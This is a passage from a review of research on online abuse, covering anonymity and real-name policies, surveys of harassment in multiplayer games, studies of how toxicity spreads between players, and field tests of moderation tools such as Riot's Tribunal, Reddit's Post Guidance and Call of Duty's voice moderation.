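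Game companies later began requiring phone numbers. Since 2017, Valve has required each Dota 2 account to have its own number to play ranked matches, and Blizzard launched Overwatch 2 with a similar check in October 2022. Opponents never see the number, so any effect on abuse has to come from making it harder to start again with a new account.

Overwatch 2 shows why the effect of phone checks on abuse is hard to measure. The original game cost money and its successor was free, so the phone check partly replaced a price that had made second accounts expensive. Blizzard also exempted most existing players within days, after complaints. Comparing abuse before and after the launch would mix the effect of the phone check with the effects of a lower price and an influx of new players. A cleaner test would introduce the check in one region or for a randomly selected group of accounts, and count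 repeat offenders as well as total reports.

### Throwaway accounts and banned users who return

When the Huffington Post allowed easy anonymity, users blocked by its moderators could return under another username. After December 2013, they also needed a new Facebook account. The number of people commenting fell to a fraction of its earlier level. Moore and colleagues count this partly as a success, because the change removed fake accounts and made it harder for blocked users to return. But they can't say how many of the missing users had been banned, because the data don't distinguish banned users who returned under a new name from newcomers, or those who gave up from readers who lost interest.

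One-off commenters swear more than regulars. On the Korean nickname forum before the law, 19 per cent of the posts by people who posted once in a month contained a swear word, compared with 2 per cent of the posts by people who posted more than fifteen times. On the newspaper forum, where everyone used a real name, the figures were 22 per cent and zero, so the gap doesn't depend on hidden or disposable names. Many people who post once have probably come because something made them angry, and regulars have a reputation in the forum to lose.

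Disqus, which ran TechCrunch's earlier comment system, published figures rating 61 per cent of pseudonymous posts on its own network as positive, compared with 51 per cent of posts under real identities and 34 per cent of those under no fixed identity. The company was promoting pseudonyms at the time, and people who create a lasting account are probably already better disposed towards a site.

### Departures, moderation and what researchers counted

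When a site changes its rules, some people leave, and a drop in abuse may only mean that abusive people have gone elsewhere. That may be enough for the site, but it should not be enough for a government that wants less abuse overall. The Korean judges thought the law was driving users to foreign services, and a count of swear words on a Korean forum would miss what those users wrote there. Poynter (2014) reported that users also left the Huffington Post, angry over what they saw as broken promises about the new system. They cannot all have been abusive.

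Moderation is a harder problem, because outsiders rarely see it. The Huffington Post used both human and automatic moderation throughout, and Moore and colleagues don't know how the policies changed between stages. They suggest intensive moderation of the politics section may account for some of the improvement under pseudonyms. A company trying to clean up its comments is likely to make several changes at once.

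The studies also use such different measures that they can seem to disagree when they are describing different things. Word lists miss politely phrased threats and flag friendly swearing. Moore and colleagues cite Rossini's finding that people were 80 per cent less likely to justify an opinion on Facebook than on news sites, even though discussion on Facebook may be more civil. A week after TechCrunch switched its comments to Facebook, its editors asked readers whether the comments had become too sycophantic.

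Studies of China's 2017 real-name policy found equally mixed effects on outcomes other than abuse. Li and Hui found that the policy reduced piracy on three forums only briefly and increased it in the long run. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* reports that the quality of information on an investment platform improved after verification.

### Real names, lasting names or costly accounts

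| Change | Name that readers saw | Replacing an account | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean nickname forum, 2007 | Nickname, as before | Probably no harder, since sites already checked sign-ups | Less swearing, but former swearers as likely to repeat |
| Military site bans anonymous posts | Pseudonym or real name | Not known | Negative comments almost gone |
| Military site bans pseudonyms | Real name | Not known | No noticeable change |
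| Huffington Post, December 2013 | Chosen name, as before | Harder | Less swearing, more complex comments |
| Huffington Post, June 2014 | Facebook name | About as hard as before | Less complex comments |
| TechCrunch, 2011 | Mostly Facebook names | Harder | Slightly less swearing |

Showing real names to readers has the weakest support. It made no visible difference on the military site, where users already had pseudonyms, and named commenters on the petition site were if anything more aggressive. The best evidence for it comes from TechCrunch, but the improvement there was small, and accounts became harder to replace at the same time. Making people traceable to the authorities did little in Korea, but the law mostly confirmed existing practice, so it was a poor test.

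The Huffington Post's December change is the strongest evidence that making accounts harder to get improves conduct, because conduct improved while people could keep the names they had chosen. It doesn't show whether the effort itself or the lasting names that result made the difference, since people tend to keep an account that is hard to replace, and other commenters start to recognise it. Conduct also improved among those who stayed, which suggests that removing trolls wasn't the only cause. Perhaps these commenters cared about their reputations, or just had a quieter place to talk. To separate the effect of effort from that of lasting names, a site would have to make accounts hard to get while hiding commenters' histories from one another, or display lasting histories on accounts that anyone could easily replace.

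## Surveys and match records from online games

Free-to-play games resemble the last of these arrangements. Anyone can open a free account, which then builds up a rank and a match history. Surveys of players and publishers' match records suggest that most players meet abuse, that many have learned to put up with it, and that it spreads between players during matches.

### How many players meet abuse

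The best-known figures come from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred. For the ADL's *Hate is No Game*, published in February 2024, the market researcher Newzoo surveyed 1,971 people aged 10 to 45 in August 2023 and weighted the answers to match the US gaming population. Among adults who played online multiplayer games, 76 per cent said they had experienced harassment in the previous six months. The figure had been 83 per cent in 2021 and 86 per cent in 2022, and this was its first fall since the series began in 2019.

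Harassment here includes name-calling, trolling and exclusion from a game as well as threats and stalking. In Statista's *Most common forms of harassment while playing online video games*, 67 per cent of the 2023 respondents said other players had called them offensive names. More than seven in ten adults in an earlier ADL survey reported physical threats, stalking or sustained harassment, according to The Forward's *22% of adult Jewish gamers faced antisemitic harassment while playing, survey finds*.

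Survey results for young people depend heavily on wording. In 2023, 75 per cent of players aged 10 to 17 reported harassment of some kind, and 37 per cent reported harassment over their identity. Romhányi's doctoral dissertation, *Technologies of Social Safety and Moderation in Multiplayer Online Games* (2026), mistakenly gives 37 per cent as the share of children who experienced any harassment. It also cites a Pew Research Center finding that 43 per cent of teenagers in the same year said someone had harassed or bullied them while they played online. A teenager whose teammate deliberately ruined a match might select that from a list of harassing acts but not call it bullying.

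Two academic surveys report similar headline numbers from very different samples. *Hate speech and hate-based harassment in online games* (Wells, Romhányi and Steinkuehler, 2025) surveyed 602 players aged 13 to 25 about hate speech and about harassment over gender, ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation or disability. *Culturally justified hate* (Kowert, Kilmer and Newhouse, 2024), from the mental health charity Take This and the Middlebury Institute, asked 361 adults which of 18 kinds of conduct they had suffered, witnessed or done.

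| Survey | Who answered | What the question covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL, August 2023 | 1,971 US players aged 10–45, weighted to match the gaming population | Harassment in the past six months | 76% of adults, 75% of those aged 10–17 |
| Wells and colleagues, March to June 2022 | 602 volunteers, mostly from schools and universities in the south-western US | Hate speech and identity-based harassment, no time limit | 84.9% met hate speech, 82.2% saw harassment, 38.2% were targets |
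| Kowert and colleagues, early 2023 | 361 adult volunteers in the US and UK | Any of 18 kinds of conduct, no time limit | 82.3% were targets, 88.1% were witnesses |

The 18 items on Kowert and colleagues' list include cheating, sending the same message repeatedly, and playing in a way most players don't intend, which are annoying but aren't abuse of another participant. Smaller shares of respondents had been targets of the items that clearly are abuse, with 48 per cent for hate speech, 40 per cent for sexual harassment and 36 per cent for threats of violence. Wells and colleagues measured hate speech with statements such as "white genocide is real", which a player can say without aiming it at anyone in the match. Their harassment question is closer to what most people mean by abuse.

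### Volunteers and "ever" questions

People who volunteer for a survey about harassment are more likely than other players to have experienced it. Wells and colleagues recruited with fliers that described the study as about "negative experiences" in online games. Kowert and colleagues shared their survey through social media and their own contacts, who probably care more about the subject than the average player does. ADL's sample is better because Newzoo recruited it to represent players in general and balanced it by age, gender and other characteristics.

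Asking players whether something has ever happened pushes figures up in a different way. If one match in a hundred contains abuse, a player has about a 95 per cent chance of meeting it at least once in 300 matches. Regular players get through 300 matches quickly, so this effect can be large even over ADL's six-month window.

In Wells and colleagues' survey, 84.9 per cent of respondents had encountered hate speech, but the average frequency was 1.9 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), which corresponds to "rarely". The typical respondent saw identity-based harassment "sometimes" and was "never" its target. Only 7 per cent admitted harassing others in this way, but people have reason to understate this even in an anonymous survey.

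Surveys can also understate abuse. A survey of current players misses those who quit because of it. Wells and colleagues found that women were more likely than men to leave the match or take a break after hearing hate speech, while men were more likely to laugh or ignore it. They suggest that the people who keep playing, and so shape the culture, may increasingly be those who are not targeted. Players who have come to see insults as banter may also not report them as harassment. When fewer players said in 2023 that harassment had made them quit a game, ADL noted that their experiences might have improved or their tolerance might have grown.

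### Why players put up with it

Moral disengagement is Albert Bandura's term for the ways people excuse conduct that their own standards would condemn, such as giving it a milder name, playing down the harm, or treating the victim as less than fully human. In *Don't You Know That You're Toxic*, Beres, Frommel and colleagues (2021) tested whether this explains tolerance of abuse in games. They had 106 people listen to three recordings of voice chat from the team shooter Overwatch, each about eight minutes long. In the worst one, players used a slur for disabled people, mocked a woman for her gender and traded sexual insults.

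Listeners gave that recording an average toxicity rating of 4.8 out of 7. When asked whether they would have reported the players, 45 said yes, 56 said no and 5 were unsure. Many of those who wouldn't report it described it as friendly trash talk or said this was how people talk in online games. Others found it unpleasant but not bad enough to report, often because nobody in the recording seemed upset. Some would have reported a threat, the publication of someone's private details or cheating, and some felt it was none of their business.

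People who scored higher on three forms of moral disengagement rated the recording as less toxic. Dehumanisation had the strongest link, with each extra point on its seven-point scale associated with a rating about half a point lower. People who scored higher on toxic disinhibition, measured by items such as not minding writing insults online because it's anonymous, also rated the recording as less toxic. An aggressive temperament was not significantly linked to ratings, so people do not seem to need one to tolerate abuse.

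Beres and colleagues propose a cycle in which people who approve of abuse commit more of it, and committing it makes them approve of it more. A single questionnaire can't show a cycle, and some of the results don't fit the idea that playing makes people more tolerant of abuse. Participants who identified more strongly as gamers rated the recording as more toxic (r = 0.24). Wells and colleagues found no link between how much or how long people had played and how dangerous they thought hate speech was.

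Players may recognise abuse more readily than the idea of normalisation implies and still expect it. Kowert and colleagues found that 80 per cent of respondents thought toxic behaviour had become a normal part of gaming, and 71 per cent thought hateful behaviour had. These answers describe beliefs about gaming culture, not approval of it. Women were more likely than men to hold both beliefs and reported more distress. One father told ADL's interviewers that he tries to teach children early that this is how games are.

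If anonymous people follow their group's norms, as SIDE predicts, newcomers who come to believe that other players accept abuse may become abusive themselves, even if most of those players privately dislike it.

### How tolerance keeps abuse out of the reports

In ADL's survey, a third of players reported the harassment they experienced or saw, about the same as in 2020. Many said they didn't report it because they considered it part of gaming. In follow-up interviews, players called reporting tedious, and a few called it snitching. Those who did report rarely learned what happened next.

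Kowert and colleagues' survey appears to show the opposite, with about 90 per cent of both witnesses and targets saying they had reported or blocked an offender. But the questionnaire combined reporting and blocking in a single option, and a player who blocks someone may not report them to the publisher. It also asked how people had ever responded, so one report in ten years would count.

Kwak, Blackburn and Han analysed a few million player reports from League of Legends, a team strategy game, for *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (2015). They found that players were surprisingly reluctant to report others, although explicit requests to do so made them considerably more willing. Players also reported teammates and opponents differently, and people who had experienced an incident often saw it differently from the neutral players who later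 judged it.

Publishers rely heavily on reports to find offenders, so moderation suffers when players don't report abuse. In World of Tanks, for example, five reports lead to a suspension. An abusive player whom no one reports keeps playing, and everyone in the match sees that the abuse had no consequences. Romhányi concludes from a survey of young adults that both retaliating and leaving abuse unchallenged entrench the norms behind it. The same survey found that experience and victimisation also helped some players cope constructively, though less strongly. Under-reporting also affects research, since many studies of match records identify abuse by counting reports.

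### Reported conduct in World of Tanks

In World of Tanks, players fight tank battles of up to 15 minutes, usually between two teams of 15. *Viral vitriol* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2020) used the publisher's records of more than 1.3 million battles in the Americas during March 2018, with nearly 500,000 reports of bad conduct. The records contained no chat, and the study treated a player as toxic if anyone had reported them that month. This category is much wider than abuse. Of the reports, 41 per cent were for inaction or using a bot, 41 per cent for unsportsmanlike conduct, 14 per cent for "inappropriate behaviour" and 4 per cent for an offensive nickname.

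Reports were more likely when a team was weaker than its opponents or when its members' skills were uneven, although the effect of uneven skills was tiny. The type of battle mattered far more. In random battles the game assigns strangers to a team, while in clan battles players fight alongside members of a lasting group whom they expect to meet again. With team size and skill held constant, the odds that someone on a team would be reported were 11.5 times as high in random battles as in clan battles.

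Shen and colleagues then asked whether bad conduct spreads. For each day, they estimated how a player's risk of being reported for the first time changed with the number of reported incidents in that player's battles, controlling for skill, experience and the number of battles fought that day.

| Where the player met the incident | Rise in the daily risk of a first report, per extra incident |
|---|---|
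| All battles | 4% |
| Player's own team | 3% |
| Opposing team | 9% |
| Random battles | 4% |
| Clan battles | 22% |

The paper's abstract describes misconduct in a player's own team as especially contagious, but its results show that incidents in the opposing team had about three times as much effect as those in the player's own team. Shen and colleagues suggest that players were retaliating. They also suggest that misconduct is rarer in clans but spreads more easily when it happens, because people copy friends more readily than strangers.

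These figures are correlations, and contagion isn't the only possible explanation. A close, bad-tempered battle could provoke several players at once without any of them copying the others. Reporting can also be mutual. Among players whom others had reported, 73 per cent had reported somebody themselves, compared with 28 per cent of the rest. If two players fall out and report each other, the records show two offenders, and bad conduct appears to have spread from one to the other. Clan members may also be less willing to report their friends, which would make misconduct in clan battles look rarer than it is.

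### Toxic speech in Call of Duty

Studies of Call of Duty, a series of shooters, deal with these problems better. *How do the effects of toxicity in competitive online video games vary* (Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez, 2025) uses data from Modern Warfare III to estimate how exposure to toxicity changes what a player does in the same match. A simple correlation can't show whether two teammates both start swearing because they are losing, because the game matched people of similar temper, or because one provoked the other.

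The researchers used instrumental variables, a method economists often apply when they can't run an experiment. It requires an instrument, something that changes how much toxicity a player meets but doesn't otherwise affect that player's conduct. Chance in matchmaking could serve as one. If the game happens to put some players with strangers who have a long record of abuse and others with polite strangers, a difference in how the two groups then behave can't be due to their own tempers. Analysts use this chance variation to predict each player's exposure, then test whether the predicted exposure changes conduct. The result depends on the assumption that the instrument has no other effect on conduct. Abusive strangers may also play badly, for instance, and bad teammates could make a player angry even if they say nothing.

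Morrier and colleagues found that exposure to toxicity made players more likely to be toxic themselves in the same match and also affected their short-term engagement with the game. The effects varied with who the toxicity came from and with the result of the match. The reported effects were statistically significant but may be small, because match logs are usually big enough for even a slight effect to pass a significance test. The study is still better evidence of contagion than the World of Tanks figures. *Uncovering the Viral Nature of Toxicity in Competitive Online Video Games* (2024), by the same researchers, used an instrumental variable to study how toxic speech spreads among teammates in another Call of Duty title, Warzone. Mahmassani works for Activision, which publishes both games and supplied the data, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis without the company's permission.

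If abuse spreads within a match, an abusive player does harm beyond their own insults, and stopping that player early should prevent some later abuse. But abuse can also spread among people using their real names, so we can't tell from its spread whether anonymity started it.

### Usernames that attract abuse

A made-up name can hide who a player is and still reveal, or appear to reveal, what group they belong to. In *Playing with Hate*, an experiment for ADL, Schrier tested how other players react to such names. University students and other young adults played four shooters in one-hour sessions under names such as Proud2BJewish, Proud2BMuslim, Proud2BMexican, Proud2BChinese and Proud2BIsraeli, or under a control name ending in random digits. They left team voice chat on but neither spoke nor typed, so that only the name would suggest an identity.

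Some harassment occurred in 49 per cent of the 249 sessions in which the participant's name included an identity. The harassment was definitely or possibly about someone's identity in 33 per cent of sessions, and definitely so in 22 per cent. Identity-based harassment occurred in 59 per cent of sessions in Counter-Strike 2, 45 per cent in Valorant, 20 per cent in Fortnite and 8 per cent in Overwatch 2. The rate was highest for the Mexican and Jewish names, at 43 and 38 per cent. Some teammates shot at participants on purpose.

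Nobody attacked the control name in the control sessions. In Counter-Strike 2, however, 80 per cent of those sessions included some harassment or disruption, mostly from a player broadcasting religious sermons, and 30 per cent included identity-based harassment of other people. The 59 per cent figure for that game should therefore be compared with 30 per cent rather than zero. The sample was small, with few sessions for each combination of game and name. Participants knew which name they were using when they recorded what happened, and they disagreed about what counted as harassment. Some at first didn't count "Free Palestine", said to a player with a Jewish name.

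The experiment still supports the conclusion that a displayed name can draw abuse, because some insults referred directly to the name. Other players spoke up against identity-based harassment in only three of the 249 sessions. Participants nevertheless said the sessions had gone better than they expected, and that they had often heard worse.

Gender works in much the same way, except that a player's voice usually reveals it before their name does. In Wells and colleagues' survey, 67 of 165 women (41 per cent) had experienced harassment over their gender, compared with 39 of 398 men (10 per cent). ADL found that 48 per cent of women had experienced gender-based harassment. Earlier studies that Kowert and colleagues review describe women who avoid harassment by playing alone, changing groups often or playing anonymously. A woman told ADL's interviewers that abuse began once other players heard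 she was female. In a team game, though, a woman who turns off voice chat can't coordinate with her teammates.

Anonymity protects these players. A rule requiring everyone to play under their real name would remove that protection, since most first names reveal gender and many surnames suggest ethnicity or religion.

### What pseudonymous players can show about anonymity

Researchers can test whether anonymity makes players abusive only by comparing players whose names are hidden with players whose names are not. Almost all players in the games studied here have hidden names, so anonymity can't explain why one game, match or player is more abusive than another. Something else must account for most of the gap in abuse between Counter-Strike 2 and Fortnite, or between random and clan battles in World of Tanks. Anonymity could still raise the level of abuse in all of these games, but researchers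 could not detect that effect from these data.

Of these surveys, Beres and colleagues' study comes closest to measuring anonymity, through its toxic disinhibition scale. But the scale records whether people say that anonymity makes them more willing to insult others, and someone who enjoys insulting people may just find anonymity a convenient excuse. The evidence from women who hide their gender also suggests that abuse may lead people to conceal themselves. If so, the most abusive games will also have the most concealed players, even if concealment makes nobody ruder.

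The records provide slightly more evidence about the effects of how long names last and how hard they are to replace. Players use the same accounts in clan and random battles, so their names hide them equally well in both, yet teams of strangers attracted far more reports. Clan members may restrain themselves because they expect to meet again, as someone with a lasting pseudonym in a small forum would. But they also use voice chat more, know one another better and tend to be more experienced, and any of these could contribute to the difference.

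Experience alone doesn't seem to restrain players. Reported players in World of Tanks had fought an average of 16,152 battles before the study, against 7,589 for the rest, so they had more invested in their accounts. They also fought over three times as many battles during the month of the study, which gave others more chances to report them. But even after Shen and colleagues allowed for the number of battles each day, the risk of a report rose with past battles and skill. Having a valuable account may make little difference to players who don't expect to lose it.

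Of the four games in Schrier's results, Overwatch 2 had the least identity-based harassment. It requires a phone number for new accounts, but it also lets players endorse one another for good conduct, and four games are too few to separate the effects of these features. A publisher could learn more from its own records by checking how much of its abuse comes from people who have returned after a ban. Shen and colleagues cite research by Riot Games, the publisher of League of Legends, which found that most toxicity came from occasional offences by ordinary players, not from persistent offenders. If other games are similar, making new accounts harder to get would keep out some of the worst players, but it would reduce most abuse only if it made ordinary players more careful with the accounts they already have.

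## Field tests of moderation in games and forums

Riot's researchers concluded that banning the worst players would not clean up League of Legends. They coded chat from thousands of games a day as positive, neutral or negative. According to Scientific American's *Can a Video Game Company Tame Toxic Behavior?*, the roughly 1 per cent of players who were consistently toxic produced only about 5 per cent of the toxicity. Riot therefore tried to change how ordinary players behaved on their existing accounts. Other game companies and forums have run similar tests. Nearly everyone in these tests kept their pseudonym, so any improvement came without real names.

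The tools work in four ways, and each depends on something different about the user.

| Mechanism | Examples | What it needs from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the norm | Posted rules, messages before a match, reasons for a removal or ban | Reads the message and wants to fit in, or at least to avoid trouble |
| Adding friction | Prompts during drafting, chat that players must switch on | Acts on impulse or tires of extra effort |
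| Punishing the account | Bans, chat limits, exclusion from ranked play | Cares about the account and can't cheaply replace it |
| Removing the audience | Mutes, deleted comments, closed communities | Wants a reaction and has no equally good place to get one |

Some tools combine two of these. A ban that comes with an explanation, for instance, both punishes the account and states a norm.

### Stating the norm

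The best test of posted rules was in r/science, a large Reddit community for discussing research. In a 2019 study, Matias randomly chose which of 2,190 discussions there would have a message at the top that welcomed newcomers and explained how moderators enforced the rules. About 70 per cent more newcomers commented in discussions with the message, and they were about 8 percentage points more likely to follow the rules. *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions* gives the second figure as 8 per cent, which would be a smaller gain.

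The rise in comments matters because a message that scared people away would also have reduced abuse. The moderators of r/science remove jokes and off-topic remarks as well as insults, so following the rules there involves more than not insulting people. However, *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) cites the experiment as evidence that visible rules prevent harassing conversations.

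Riot tried something similar on a larger scale in late 2012. Its team tested 24 messages in three colours and at different times in the game, comparing 216 conditions with players who saw no message. A warning that teammates perform worse after harassment reduced offensive language by 11 per cent, negative attitudes by 8.3 per cent and verbal abuse by 6.2 per cent, but only the red version had a strong effect. Jeffrey Lin, who led the research, presented some of the results at a developers' conference. In *GDC*, a summary of the talk, Cummings (2013) reports that every measure of toxicity rose when players saw the question "Who will be the most sportsmanlike?" in red.

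With 216 conditions, about eleven would differ from the control group by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold, and Riot has released only a few of its comparisons. An effect that appears in one colour but not another could easily be due to chance. Lin found the improvements too small and brief to change the game's culture.

Messages may do even less outside an established community. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) showed 4,081 people a simulated newsfeed. Those who received a nudge saw one of seven kinds of message on entry. One described what most people do, another described what most people approve of, and others encouraged empathy or deliberation. None significantly reduced engagement with harmful content such as hate speech. The participants had not joined a group whose rules they might want to follow, as newcomers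 to r/science had. SIDE would predict that messages have less effect without such a group. However, the study measured engagement with harmful posts on a mock feed, which is different from writing them.

Moderators can also state the norm after someone has broken it. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, studied 32 million Reddit posts. Users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have another post removed later, and explanations from bots worked about as well as those from human moderators. The study was observational, and moderators who explain removals may also run better communities in other ways. Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024), in *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, cite further work suggesting that onlookers learn a community's norms from moderators' public explanations.

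*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) uses chatbots to intervene with people who have posted toxic comments. A conversation requires more of users than a posted rule does, because they have to stay and reply.

### Adding friction

League of Legends originally let opposing teams chat with each other by default. In one of its earliest experiments, Riot switched this off but let players turn it back on. Kotaku quoted the results from Wired. In the week before the change, players reported that more than 80 per cent of chat between opponents was negative. A week after it, negative chat had fallen by more than 30 per cent and positive chat had risen by nearly 35 per cent. Cummings adds that the share of games without any chat stayed at 46 to 47 per cent, so the change doesn't seem to have worked simply by silencing everyone.

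Having to open a menu and change a setting would stop a player who gets angry halfway through a match, but not one determined to insult an opponent, because it takes only a few seconds. This fits Riot's finding that most abuse comes from ordinary players on a bad day. But the comparison covers only one week before and one week after the change and has no control group, so it can't show whether the improvement lasted.

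Riot Games' *Disabling /All Chat* (2021) announced that the company would remove opposing-team chat from matchmade League of Legends games, because players had complained of rising verbal abuse and negative exchanges outweighed positive ones. Responses varied between regions, and Riot reduced the plan to a test over two game updates in the most receptive regions, according to Esports News UK's *All-chat is being removed from League of Legends to ‘address verbal abuse’* (2021). Riot said it would judge the test by reports of verbal abuse, penalty rates and surveys. Number13, a small gaming site, reported that the chat stayed off in the test regions and on everywhere else. Riot was presumably satisfied with the results, but players in the test regions had been the most willing to give up the chat, so the effect might have been different elsewhere.

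Neither version changed chat within a team. Game Developer reported that Riot's developers acknowledged abuse happens there too, but said players need team chat to coordinate. The benefit of restricting chat between opposing teams depends on how much of the abuse occurs there. According to Knoop, in *Riot is disabling cross-team chat in League of Legends*, when Ubisoft made team-only chat the default in the shooter Rainbow Six Siege in 2020, it cited data and said that close to 85 per cent of toxicity came from chat between teams.

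Forums can intervene while someone is writing a post. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros et al., 2022) reports a randomised experiment in which Twitter asked people to reconsider when they were about to post something offensive. Those who saw the prompt posted 6 per cent fewer offensive tweets than the control group. They also wrote fewer offensive tweets later on, so the prompt's effect may have lasted beyond a single tweet.

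Reddit's Post Guidance feature lets the moderators of each community write rules that apply while people draft posts. In r/AskReddit, for example, a post title has to end with a question mark, and the feature can show a message and block the post until it does. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, two of whom worked at Reddit, tested the feature in 33 communities that had volunteered. Over 63 days they randomly assigned 97,616 people who started drafting a post to have the feature or not, and followed each person for 28 days.

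| Outcome for people with Post Guidance | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Posts started | −5.7% |
| Posts submitted | −13% |
| Posts still up after 72 hours | +5.8% |
| Posts that other users reported | −9.4% |
| Posts that Reddit's automatic filter removed | −34.9% |
| Posts that human moderators removed | +2.7%, not statistically significant |

People submitted fewer posts, but more posts survived, so some people gave up and others presumably fixed their posts. The effect was similar for newcomers and veterans, and the feature did not change how active people were in the community afterwards. This experiment has the strongest design of any described here, but it measured rule-breaking in general. The rules matched keywords and text patterns, which catch a missing question mark far more easily than an insult. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that machine learning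 could extend the feature to rules such as "Be kind".

### Punishing the account

In May 2011 Riot introduced the Tribunal, in which League of Legends players voted on whether to punish other players. Blackburn and Kwak (2014) describe the process in *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games*. Once others had reported a player hundreds of times over dozens of matches, Riot put up to five of those matches into a case, with the chat logs, scoreboard and comments from the reports. It removed all names so voters could not favour a friend. Riot also limited how many cases a person could judge per day and set a minimum time for each decision. According to *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games*, about 100 to 150 people voted on each case, and a guilty verdict could bring anything from a week's ban to a permanent one.

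By March 2013 players had cast 105 million votes. Lin said they agreed with Riot's staff about 80 per cent of the time, with the staff more severe, and MIT Technology Review later reported that he gave a figure of 98 per cent. Both figures come from Riot. Blackburn and Kwak independently collected 1.46 million cases from three regions and trained a program that could tell guilty from innocent verdicts about 80 per cent of the time, so the votes followed a fairly consistent standard. However, voters saw only players whom others had reported many times, and players who tolerate abuse don't report it.

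Lin saw the Tribunal as a way for players to set their own norms, and racial and homophobic slurs drew some of the heaviest condemnation. But many players did not know why Riot had banned them, and continued to behave badly when they came back. Riot then began sending "reform cards" with the reasons for the ban. Of players told only what kind of behaviour they had been punished for, 50 per cent did nothing to warrant another punishment in the next three months, compared with 70 per cent of those who received a card with the Tribunal's judgement and the chat that had led to the ban. These cards could arrive two weeks to a month after the offence. When Riot automated the process and sent feedback within minutes, the rate rose to 92 per cent.

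These are company figures, and they probably overstate how much the punishments changed people. If most offenders are ordinary players on a bad day, many would have behaved normally afterwards without any punishment. The players who received fast automated feedback may also have differed from those whose cases went to the Tribunal. Banned players could also open new accounts for free. If Riot tracked accounts rather than individual players, someone who kept insulting people from a new account would have counted as reformed, because the old account showed no further abuse.

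Riot wanted to move away from bans, partly so that people could keep playing on their main account. For three months in 2013 it tested a mode that limited how much punished players could type. When Riot combined this mode with bans, 15 per cent fewer players returned to the Tribunal within a month, according to Riot's announcement, reposted in League of Balkan's *Restricted Chat Experiment Results!* (2013). In *Inside the Largest Virtual Psychology Lab In the World*, on the site Slashdot, bearhuntz quotes another account that gives 20 per cent fewer abuse reports after a period of restricted chat.

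Riot Games (2023) announced a penalty that relies even more on the account's value to the player. Players punished by its systems would have to play other kinds of matches before returning to ranked ones. This matters to a player who has spent years climbing the rankings, but not to someone who never plays ranked matches. Most companies still use blunter penalties. *Analyzing Codes of Conduct for Online Safety in Video Games at Scale* (2026) found that suspensions and bans, often for the whole account, are the main penalties in games' published rules, although some games restrict only the features that a player misused.

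### Voice moderation in Call of Duty

Activision can mute an abusive Call of Duty player without banning them. It uses ToxMod, a program by the start-up Modulate that scans voice chat for signs of abuse and sends likely violations to Activision's moderators. Modulate first tried to sell voice-changing software. *Hearing the Problem* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2025), a business-school case study, reports that game studios asked whether the software could make every woman sound male so that harassers would leave them alone. Modulate's chief executive, Mike Pappas, did not want to tell innocent players to hide who they were, and the company turned to detecting abuse instead.

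Activision began an English-only trial of ToxMod, Modulate's voice moderation system, in North America on 30 August 2023, and extended the system worldwide except Asia on 10 November. The trial compared players under voice moderation with a control group. Modulate's *The Impact of AI Voice Moderation* estimates that at least a quarter of Modern Warfare II players in the control group heard severe harassment, about 90 per cent of it over gender or sex. Modulate (2024) reports 25 per cent less exposure under moderation, while Olaizola Rosenblat reports a fall of 25 to 33 per cent over the two months and a 28 per cent rise in player retention. If the companies assigned players at random, the difference is good evidence that the system worked. But both companies had an interest in the result, and ToxMod itself measured the abuse, so the results leave out any insults it failed to detect.

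About half of the offences came from first-time offenders, which agrees with Riot's finding. The system also caught abuse that players had not reported. According to Call of Duty's *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report* (2024), one in five users had reported the behaviour the system detected. Modulate found evidence of a violation that Activision could act on in only about 23 per cent of the reports that players sent.

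Activision's later figures are harder to interpret because they describe changes over time without a control group. In August 2023, before voice moderation began, Call of Duty (2023) reported that 20 per cent of players did not reoffend after a first warning. In October 2024, Call of Duty's *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report* (2024) gave a figure of 80 per cent for players who had received a voice chat penalty. The two figures are not comparable, because voice chat penalties, unlike warnings, can include a mute, and a muted player can't reoffend by voice until the mute ends.

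The same 2024 update reported that exposure to abusive voice chat had fallen by 43 per cent since January, and that the number of repeat offenders had fallen by 67 per cent since Activision improved its enforcement in June. Call of Duty's *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025) reported that repeat offences had fallen by a further 43 per cent in Black Ops 6 and 38 per cent in Warzone since December 2024. By then, Activision had sent over 8 million warnings and imposed more than 8.3 million penalties in about a year. Some of the decline may be due to changes in the mix of players as each new game replaced the last.

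Researchers outside the platforms have found it hard to run their own tests. Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2026), in *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, attribute this to restricted access to platform data and the rarity of toxic posts. They instead had language models play social media users with assigned personalities, and ran each conversation with and without moderation. In these simulations, messages tailored to the offender worked better than a standard one, but this still needs to be tested on people.

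Researchers can also create their own communities, which gives them far more control than they would have in an existing forum. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* describes six Reddit communities to which the researchers randomly assigned participants for four weeks. In two of them, moderation emphasised civility. But with only two communities per condition, a few quarrelsome members could sway the comparison.

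### Removing the audience

When Activision mutes a player, the rest of the match no longer hears them. Muting therefore protects other players even from offenders who ignore rules and don't care about their accounts. But it changes an offender's behaviour only if it deprives them of something they wanted.

In 2015, Reddit closed several communities, including one devoted to mocking fat people and another to racism. Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, studied more than 100 million posts and comments and used lists of hateful terms to compare members' behaviour before and after the closures. More members than expected stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed used at least 80 per cent less hate speech, and the communities they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful. Because Reddit had closed the communities rather than just banning individual accounts, members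 could not find their old audience on the site by registering new accounts.

The drop may look larger than it was, because the terms came from the banned communities, and people may use a group's slang less once the group is gone. The researchers also couldn't track users who left Reddit. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues review evidence that platform bans reduce a community's reach but can drive some members into smaller, more radical communities.

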